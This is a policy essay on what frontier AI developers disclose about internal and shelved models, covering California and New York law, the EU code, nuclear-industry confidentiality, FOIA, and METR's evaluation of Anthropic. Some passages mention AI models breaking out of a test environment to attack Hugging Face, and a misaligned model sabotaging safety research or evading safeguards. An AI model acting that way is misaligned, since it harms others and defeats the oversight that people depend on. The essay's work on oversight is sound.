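In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that SB 53 and the EU code both touch on internal use without specifying what companies should disclose about it. The paper tries to supply those details for models that do a developer's most sensitive work, such as writing training code, generating training data or running safety tests, whether or not the public can use the same models.

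Their proposed disclosures cover a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They would give priority to four questions that they think companies can answer at little cost:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
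- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The question about abilities would be the most useful one for a shelved model. An honest answer would show that the company was using a model much better at biology than anything it sold. But the proposal covers only models in use. Charnock and colleagues treat unreleased models as a related problem with its own risks, including theft, so a model locked away after a failed test could fall outside their reporting scheme too.

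They give several reasons for openness. Regulators cannot judge risks they do not know about, and a misaligned internal model could sabotage safety research or corrupt its successor's training data. Outside scrutiny also finds mistakes. For example, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Past disclosures give outsiders something to compare with a company's later claims.

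They also give reasons for caution about disclosure. Details of a safeguard could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around it. Competitors could infer from computing budgets that a new model was in training and feel pressure to speed up their own work. Companies might also examine themselves less closely if they had to publish what they found, or they might point to a rival's weaker practices as proof that their own were good enough.

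Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Some information could become public after a short delay. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its internal models changes significantly.

They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published safety frameworks create a written record that regulators can later hold against a company. This argument is less convincing for the confidential summaries, which a few officials read without access to the models. A fine of at most $1 million per violation is also small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Direct inspection would be better evidence. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR study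 from May 2026 for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models.

### Employees who can contradict a report

If a company leaves something out of a confidential report, its employees may be the only people able to tell the regulator. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

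The Act requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems. Developers must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, but not with anyone accused in them. If an employee sues and shows that reporting a problem contributed to their being fired or otherwise punished, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

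These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who happens to see a worrying test result may not qualify, nor may a contractor. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports critics' complaint that late amendments narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report legal violations to the government. SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include the press or OES, which receives the company's own reports.

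The Act's protection for an employee who reports concerns about a shelved model depends on what the company did wrong. If researchers are using the model and the company leaves a completed risk assessment out of its quarterly summary, a safety employee can report a violation. If the company is storing the model and no one is using it, the company has probably broken no rule. The employee would then have to argue that keeping the model posed a specific and substantial danger, perhaps because security was poor. An employee who only thought the public should know about the failed test would have little protection.

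New York offers less, since its final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own and doesn't require an outside audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU code lists not retaliating against whistleblowers as one example of a healthy risk culture, but this doesn't give employees a right they can enforce in court. Their legal protection comes from the EU's whistleblower directive and each member state's laws, which the code leaves in place.

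### The first year of SB 53

There is little public evidence of how well these regimes work, partly because much of the reporting is confidential. California's first combined report is not due until January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026) still treats important questions about implementing SB 53 as California's to decide.

The clearest test of these reporting rules was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake. The attack fell outside the Act's definitions because it killed and injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and because the provision on unauthorised access covers the developer's own model weights, not another company's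 computers. OpenAI might have had to report the attack if the models had deceived it to get around its controls, but breaking out of a test environment does not necessarily involve deception. The EU code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly includes cyberattacks and seems to fit the attack much better.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the alarm over such incidents by telling state agencies to write new safety rules, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order revived parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced "next steps" towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. Officials could use this work to close the gap for shelved models,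 though a standard that only specified when companies must stop would leave it open.

### Whether federal law will take over

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill that would also override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government stop the release of unsafe models.

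Neither proposal had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

Federal rules could reduce what the states learn even without overriding state law. California may let companies follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, even if the federal rule doesn't require them to report to the state. New York has a similar option but requires a copy of each report. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer whose contract with a federal agency forbade it to discuss a model under review might therefore be able to withhold information about that model from California.

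The Senate proposal would make some decisions to hold back models more visible, because a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court, where filings are normally public unless a judge seals them. If a developer shelved its own model, it would have no government decision to challenge, and the public could know as little as it does under SB 53.

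## Confidential safety reports from US nuclear operators

A developer with no legal duty to report a shelved model could still voluntarily report it to someone it trusted to keep the report private. American nuclear power companies have had a similar arrangement since 1979. They let an industry body inspect their plants and criticise them frankly. The federal regulator may read the results but has agreed not to publish them. A lawsuit over public access to some of these reports changed how much company information US agencies could keep secret.

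### The industry's own inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the regulator's requirements was not enough. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, quotes the commission's advice that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979.

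INPO operates alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, inspects them and can fine their owners. INPO has no legal power over the plants, but it sets higher standards than the law does. The companies had a selfish reason to accept those standards, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant. In its chapter of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026, INPO still gives this shared risk as the reason its members support it.

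An INPO team that includes staff from other utilities visits each plant about every two years. It watches crews handle simulated emergencies and examines maintenance, engineering and training. INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and tells the utility's chief executive the result in person. If a company ignores serious problems, INPO can go to its board of directors and eventually suspend its membership. An insurer owned by the utilities also receives the reports, and the results affect members' premiums.

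INPO's event reports cover mishaps at one plant that could happen at others. In February 1990, for example, INPO warned members about a type of relief valve that could open too early. A badly adjusted valve could disable a system needed to shut the reactor down safely.

INPO gave the NRC access to its reports so that the NRC could judge INPO's work and the two bodies could avoid duplicating effort. INPO expressly required that the NRC not publish the reports without its consent. INPO officials told GAO that plant staff would be less open if the public could read the reports. They also thought that public criticism would make a utility defensive and lead it to aim for the legal minimum instead of doing better. The evaluations concentrate on shortcomings against a very high standard, so a reader might mistake a good plant for a dangerous one.

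### Testing the candour argument

INPO's case depends on three claims: that people report more when their reports stay private, that more reports reveal more hazards, and that the regulator still sees them. If all three are true, the public gives up some information and gets safer plants in return.

The first claim is plausible. An operator who tells an INPO visitor that the night crew skips a safety check would probably not tell a newspaper. But the people with the most power over that operator still learn what the reports say, since the employer gets a copy and the insurer may charge more because of it. If staff are candid anyway, they may fear journalists and lawyers more than readers in general. Utilities must also report events such as shutdowns to the NRC, which publishes those reports, so publicity does not stop companies from reporting basic facts when the law requires it. It could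 still discourage them from volunteering opinions, such as that the plant's managers ignore warnings.

Some evidence supports the second claim. INPO's event reports clearly spread news of hazards, sometimes faster than the NRC did. Over about two years, NRC staff identified roughly a dozen problems that deserved a notice to the industry, including the valve problem, then found that INPO had already sent a warning. However, the NRC had spotted the same problems itself, and much of the factual information about such events was already public. These cases show the value of passing warnings between plants quickly, which does not require keeping them from the public. The plant evaluations depend more on frank conversation and may have revealed hazards that nobody would otherwise have reported, but outsiders cannot read them to check.

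The third claim is the weakest. From August 1990, the NRC required the inspectors it stations at each plant to read INPO's evaluations and record that they had done so. The inspectors could not keep or copy a report or use it as a basis for regulatory action. If a report raised an urgent safety question, they could ask the utility what it was doing about it. NRC staff could not give GAO an example of using an evaluation in their oversight. They explained that INPO's findings were very general and that inspectors already knew about any significant problem, so the regulator may have learned little from the candid reports.

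When INPO finds a violation of the law, it first alerts the utility. If the utility does not report the violation to the NRC, INPO takes responsibility for making sure the NRC finds out. The public has to trust INPO to do this.

The arrangement also reduced what the regulator did itself. In the early 1980s the NRC cut one kind of in-depth inspection from ten a year to a handful because INPO was carrying out similar evaluations. The NRC also decided not to issue its own notice in the dozen cases where INPO had already sent a warning. The plants had the information, but the public lost a document showing that the regulator thought the problem might be important at other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had already sent a warning.

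### Plant performance and peer pressure

American plants perform very well by the industry's own measures. At the end of 2024, the median plant could supply more than 93% of its full output, and radiation doses and workplace accidents were near record lows. INPO attributes much of the improvement since 1979 to the industry's commitment, with INPO's support, to exceed legal requirements.

These figures cannot show how much confidentiality contributed. All US nuclear utilities belong to INPO, so there is no group of similar plants with public evaluations to compare them with. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, credits INPO but also a strong regulator, a change in the NRC's approach to risk and the utilities' own safety culture. Utilities also lose money whenever a reactor is shut down,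 so they have a good reason to maintain it. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, although INPO's reports were as confidential as before.

Peer pressure may explain more of the nuclear industry's improvement after Three Mile Island than secrecy does. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees presents that improvement as a surprising success of self-regulation by companies that acted as a community. Each company's future depended on how carefully the others ran their reactors. Peer pressure works only if companies know something about one another's performance. They can learn about it through INPO, which has a board made up largely of utility chief executives and expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. Some of the benefit that INPO attributes to confidentiality may therefore come from showing a plant's problems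 to people who understand them and have a reason to insist on repairs.

Peer pressure also had limits. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years without getting it to change. Backed by the regulator's order, INPO and other utilities then put heavy pressure on the owner.

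In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, notes that GAO and others had criticised the NRC, too, for being slow to notice when plants were getting worse. The group began monitoring safety at ten plants itself, but without access to INPO's scores, which might have answered its questions.

### Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, filed a FOIA request for a series of INPO reports on the construction and operation of nuclear plants. The NRC refused under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information" that is "privileged or confidential".

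Courts then used a test from a 1974 case, National Parks v. Morton, to decide whether information was confidential. The government had to show that disclosure would either make such information harder to obtain in future or substantially harm the company's competitive position. The NRC relied mainly on the first ground, so it had to prove a version of the candour argument.

The Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) recounts that a trial judge accepted the NRC's argument in 1986 that publishing the reports would lower their quality. A year later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court sent the case back for evidence of exactly how that would happen. The trial judge ruled for the NRC again in 1990, but a second panel of appeals judges also found the evidence insufficient. Two of the panel's three members suggested that the full court reconsider the legal test.

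The full court did so on August 21, 1992, and ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It kept the National Parks test for information that companies have to submit. For information they submit voluntarily, it let the government withhold anything "of a kind that the provider would not customarily release to the public", which was a much easier test to meet. The majority reasoned that an agency will keep receiving information it has ordered a company to provide, but a company that volunteers information can stop. The NRC had the power to demand INPO's reports, but the court considered them voluntary because the agency had not used that power.

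The court thought that disclosure would probably discourage voluntary reporting, but it did not require the evidence that the two earlier panels had found missing. Under the new test, INPO only had to show that it normally kept such reports private. The ruling therefore does not prove that confidentiality makes reports more candid, although it is sometimes mistaken for proof.

According to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the four dissenters objected that the majority had departed from precedent, that its rule conflicted with FOIA's main purpose of disclosure, and that the rule ignored what kind of information the requester wanted. The last objection is especially relevant to safety reports. The majority's rule treats a warning about a reactor the same way as a confidential price list, although people living near the reactor have a much stronger claim to see the warning.

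The distinction between voluntary and compelled information was also hard to apply. The Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) advised agencies that information they require from bidders for a government contract is compelled, even though companies choose freely whether to bid. Information could count as compelled even if the requirement was informal. Test results that an AI developer gave officials in return for a government benefit might therefore have counted as compelled, even if the developer considered the submission voluntary.

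### How Argus Leader changed the test

The Supreme Court replaced both tests in 2019 in a case about food stamps. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating shop received from the programme every year. The trial judge ordered the department to release the figures because its predictions of competitive harm were speculative. A grocery trade group appealed and eventually won in the Supreme Court.

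Six justices held that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning of private or secret, according to the opinion and SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption*. The government no longer had to prove substantial competitive harm. The other three justices would have required some genuine harm to the company's business. The majority also saw no good reason to define the word differently for companies that volunteered information and companies that had to provide it, which ended the distinction from Critical Mass.

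The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* describes two conditions. The company must customarily keep the information private, or at least share it with few people. The government may also have to give some assurance of secrecy when it receives the information. Both conditions were met in the food-stamp case, so the Court did not decide whether the second is always necessary.

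The FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 may bring back part of the harm requirement. It generally lets an agency withhold a record only if the agency reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. The newspaper made its request before this rule applied, so the Supreme Court did not use it. Briefing Papers' *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader* (2022), a guide for lawyers, therefore covers the Act and the ruling together.

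### Applying the test to a delay notice

Suppose a developer voluntarily tells the Commerce Department that it is holding back a model for eight weeks because the model broke into a test network without help. A journalist then requests the notice under FOIA.

The department would first need to show that the notice contains commercial or financial information. A product's abilities and launch date probably qualify, since the nuclear reports did.

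It would then ask whether the developer normally keeps this information private. If the developer has told only its evaluators, the answer is probably yes. If it has made a public announcement, as OpenAI did about Astra, it could not call the facts in that announcement confidential, though the detailed test results might still be. Agencies can also consider industry custom. Developers often publish safety results when they release a model, so the journalist could argue that such results are not normally secret. The developer could reply that it does not publish them for models it has held back.

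Finally, the department would check what it had promised about confidentiality, whether in a letter, on a website or in a regulation. If it had already announced that it would publish the developer's name and the length of every delay, those details would lose their protection once the developer submitted them. If it had said nothing, a court could consider how the department had treated similar information, but a new programme would have no such history. The department should therefore decide what it will publish before it accepts the first notice.

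Before 2019, a developer had a legal reason to prefer voluntary reporting because voluntary reports had stronger protection from disclosure. Now a compulsory notice can be just as confidential, so Congress could require notices and still keep them secret. FOIA's Exemption 4 protects only information that the government obtains from someone else, so officials would need a different exemption for their own analysis of the model. None of FOIA's exemptions allows an agency to withhold information from Congress.

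A law that specifically exempted delay notices would be more predictable. Congress created a similar exemption in 2002 for information about critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*, public-interest groups questioned the need for that exemption and argued that its wording was too broad. An exemption for delay notices could address the objection about breadth by covering only the technical evidence.

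### NASA's reporting system for aviation

Aviation has a confidential reporting system that publishes much more than INPO does. NASA (2021) traces it to December 1974, when a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after an identical misunderstanding. The crew had told United, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

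The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, pays for most of the work, but NASA pays for the programme's director to help keep the programme independent (NASA, 2016). Staff remove the names of people and companies, along with other identifying details. They then send alerts to people who can fix the problem, and publish a newsletter, research studies and a searchable database. By May 2017 the system had received more than 1.3 million reports (NASA, 2017).

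That number is strong evidence that people will report their mistakes voluntarily, but secrecy is only one of the reasons they do. The FAA has promised not to use the reports for enforcement. If it learns of an inadvertent violation from another source, a pilot who reported it to NASA can often avoid a penalty. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the conditions, which include sending the report within ten days and having no violation on record from the previous five years.

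In an AI version of this system, a developer could send a delay notice to a body with no power to punish it, and that body could publish the hazard without naming the company. Removing names works well in aviation because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft. With only a handful of frontier developers, the company would be much easier to identify, and California's anonymised reports have the same problem. The system would probably work better for problems that several companies share, such as a safety test their models have learned to recognise, than for the delay of a particular model.

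Confidential reporting might benefit employees more than companies. NASA accepts reports directly from pilots and air traffic controllers. If AI engineers could report failed tests the same way, they would have an alternative to going to the press when their company said nothing. They would still need legal protection, because their employer might recognise them even if the report left out their names.

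### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Frontier developers have some of the same reasons to help one another as nuclear operators do. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead to strict rules for all of them. Their models can also share weaknesses, much as several plants can have the same faulty valve, so an early warning from one developer would be useful to its competitors.

But nuclear operators did not race to release new products. When INPO was founded, most utilities sold electricity in their own territories, so one that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a utility in another state. Some now compete, but INPO says they still share safety information. It tells members not to use that information for competitive advantage and considers power market data inappropriate to share. A notice that an AI developer has delayed a model is harder to separate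 from commercial information than a warning about a valve, because knowing about the delay is useful to rivals.

AI companies would find it difficult to copy the exchange of staff for the same reason. An operator from a plant in Georgia can inspect a plant in Illinois without learning how to build a better product. Few AI companies would let a rival's engineers study their most advanced unreleased model, so an industry body would need its own inspectors or independent ones.

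Nuclear operators had to answer to a government regulator, the NRC, as well as to the private INPO. The NRC licensed them, kept inspectors at their plants, and could order a shutdown if INPO's persuasion failed. The voluntary White House framework and the reporting laws in California and New York give officials much less control over an unreleased model.

Utilities could discuss their weaknesses privately with INPO, but they still had to report significant events to the regulator, the NRC, and anyone could read those reports. If AI developers copied only INPO's confidentiality, the public might never learn that one of them had held back a dangerous model.

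## What Anthropic told evaluators and investors about faster AI research in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic let staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, study confidential company data and publish their conclusions. This was more open than the practice of the American nuclear industry's own inspection body, INPO, which keeps its evaluations of plants from the public. On November 5 METR's staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic had removed most of their best evidence from the published text. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, so it had to describe its progress to investors, who could sue if it misled them.

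The events of that autumn are good evidence of how much evaluators and investors can each learn, although neither the estimate nor the share offering was about a model held back for safety. Both groups would be among the first outsiders with a claim to be told about such a model.

### The terms of access

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

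Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety. Some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would study this information and report their evidence and reasoning to everyone else.

These terms were better for METR than the earlier ones, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto that review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR began its study of research acceleration in August, before the October announcement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the resulting report.

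In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | What the company can do to their report |
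|---|---|---|
| METR's review of October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report from August | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR's assessment of November 5 | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redact any non-public information |
| METR's team at Anthropic, announced October 15 | Roughly what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors, announced in November | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

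The right to request a publication delay matters more for news that a model is being held back than for a general safety review. If OpenAI held back a model for six weeks and an assessor agreed to wait two months before publishing, the public would learn about the restraint after it had ended. An assessor can refuse the request but may worry that OpenAI will not renew the agreement.

### METR's estimate

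METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the question from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use within the company. Anthropic also gave them forecasts for a future model.

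Anthropic could decline individual requests for access, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more than it had expected. METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. A well-specified task, such as making a program pass a set of tests, has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR was unsure how far the finding applied to more open-ended work.

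The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR also repeated the calculation with models from all developers and got 1.4. It offered two possible explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. An unusually slow period before October 2025 could also make the later rate look more impressive than it was.

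The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff had not agreed on the cause. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

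### What readers of the public version can check

METR opens its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by stating that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had told METR that it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving, an analysis of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts.

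Readers can therefore follow the benchmark argument and see how the estimate changes under different assumptions, but they cannot check why METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and readers cannot check the basis for that finding either. These two judgments matter most for predicting what happens next, because if AI is causing the acceleration and nothing is about to limit it, each generation of models could help build the next one faster.

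Outsiders can do something with the public figures. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used them to estimate how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has four steps:

1. Models improve because developers use more training compute and because they find better methods. Suppose the two had contributed equally. To double the overall rate without faster growth in compute, methods would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
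2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives these equal weight, the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to methods, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so it takes more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times.
4. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to Cotra's figure.

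The agreement is less impressive than it looks because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the calculation depends on assumptions about computing and research that the redacted data might have confirmed or contradicted.

METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. California also requires developers to explain their own redactions in published safety documents, whereas here METR, which had seen the redacted evidence, could judge how much it mattered. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

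Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, admitted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish defended them by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own research. The second reason is better than ordinary commercial secrecy if you think the whole field is moving too quickly. But withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell which passages Anthropic removed for which reason.

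Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached a conclusion on the subject. Such a check would be especially useful while a developer is holding back a model. For example, comparing the division before and after Anthropic's November training delay would provide some of the best evidence of whether the company used the time for safety, as it had promised. The public knows about the dropped check because METR disclosed it.

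### How METR criticised the August risk report

METR's access was most valuable where it could compare Anthropic's private and public statements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version of its August report on the risks from its models that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

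Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic had been. Someone who read only the public version could not have noticed these omissions.

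The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of a model and counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

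Outside researchers can therefore find misleading statements and have been willing to publish their criticism, but they can be slow. METR published its criticism of the August report more than two months after the report came out. If a developer misdescribed a six-week delay, a correction that took two months would arrive after the delay was over.

### Evaluators who need the company's permission

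METR has no legal power to enter Anthropic's offices or demand its data. Anthropic chose to let METR in, could refuse its requests, dropped one of its checks and controlled what it could publish. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models for the project. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

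The usual reply is that even restricted access reveals more than any public report, and the evidence here supports that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that people looking only at released models could reasonably think there had been a single jump and no lasting change in pace. Scores from unreleased models made that much harder to believe. They also raised the benchmark estimate to about 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier. Without METR, outsiders would not have had the scores or an independent opinion of them.

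Anthropic also told METR when each model had become available to most of its employees. An evaluator with these dates would know about a model that the company used internally but never released. The confidential summaries that California and New York require might not mention such a model.

But knowing more than the public is not enough to hold a company to account. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to rely on evaluators to verify or audit AI safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A financial auditor's brief opinion is useful because accountants have agreed how to count revenue, but METR had no comparable standard for its assessment. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and METR's team was not unanimous. Other researchers,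 who could not see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

This objection is weaker when the question is simpler. Suppose a developer announces that it has stopped training a model until March. An evaluator with access to the developer's computers could confirm whether training had stopped, and that would be useful to readers even if they never saw the logs. Readers would need much more evidence to decide whether the danger justified stopping, or whether the model was safe enough to resume training in March. So an embedded evaluator could vouch fairly well that a delay happened and how long it lasted, even with most of the evidence redacted, but could not settle an argument about the reasons for it.

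The evaluators' past work suggests that heavy redaction is not inevitable either. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Apart from exceptions noted in the text, they redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Research acceleration may be harder to discuss openly, because the evidence for it describes how to build better models faster.

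Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's cooperation but urged Congress to subpoena the company and read the full assessment. A subpoena would let legislators do so without Anthropic's permission. They would still need experts to interpret the assessment, and the obvious candidates are the evaluators who have already seen it.

### The threshold in Anthropic's securities filing

A company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the American public. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold.

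Cotra summarises the two conditions in the policy. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in computing or other resources.

METR's estimate does not prove that Anthropic had met these conditions. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic had sustained a faster rate earlier, recent progress could be twice METR's baseline but less than twice the policy's. Cotra nevertheless concluded from the public assessment that the company had already crossed the threshold.

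Anthropic gave a different basis for its own statement. In the amended filing, it said it was relying "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, since an expectation is enough. But the evidence Anthropic had removed from METR's assessment included forecasts, and investors learned that the company had met its threshold without seeing the predictions behind that statement.

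Nobody has shown that METR's work caused the amendment, and securities law gave Anthropic a strong reason to make it regardless. If a registration statement is false or misleading about something material, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A warning that something "may" happen can be misleading if it has already happened.

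In 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Google kept quiet about the flaw, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued after the press revealed the flaw. In 2021 a federal appeals court let their main claims go ahead, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. An AI developer would face a similar argument if it warned investors that safety problems "could" delay its next model when it had already shelved the model.

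### Whether a listed company can keep a delay secret

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. From then on it had to publish regular financial reports and announce certain events, listed by the SEC, within four business days. The list does not include delaying a product.

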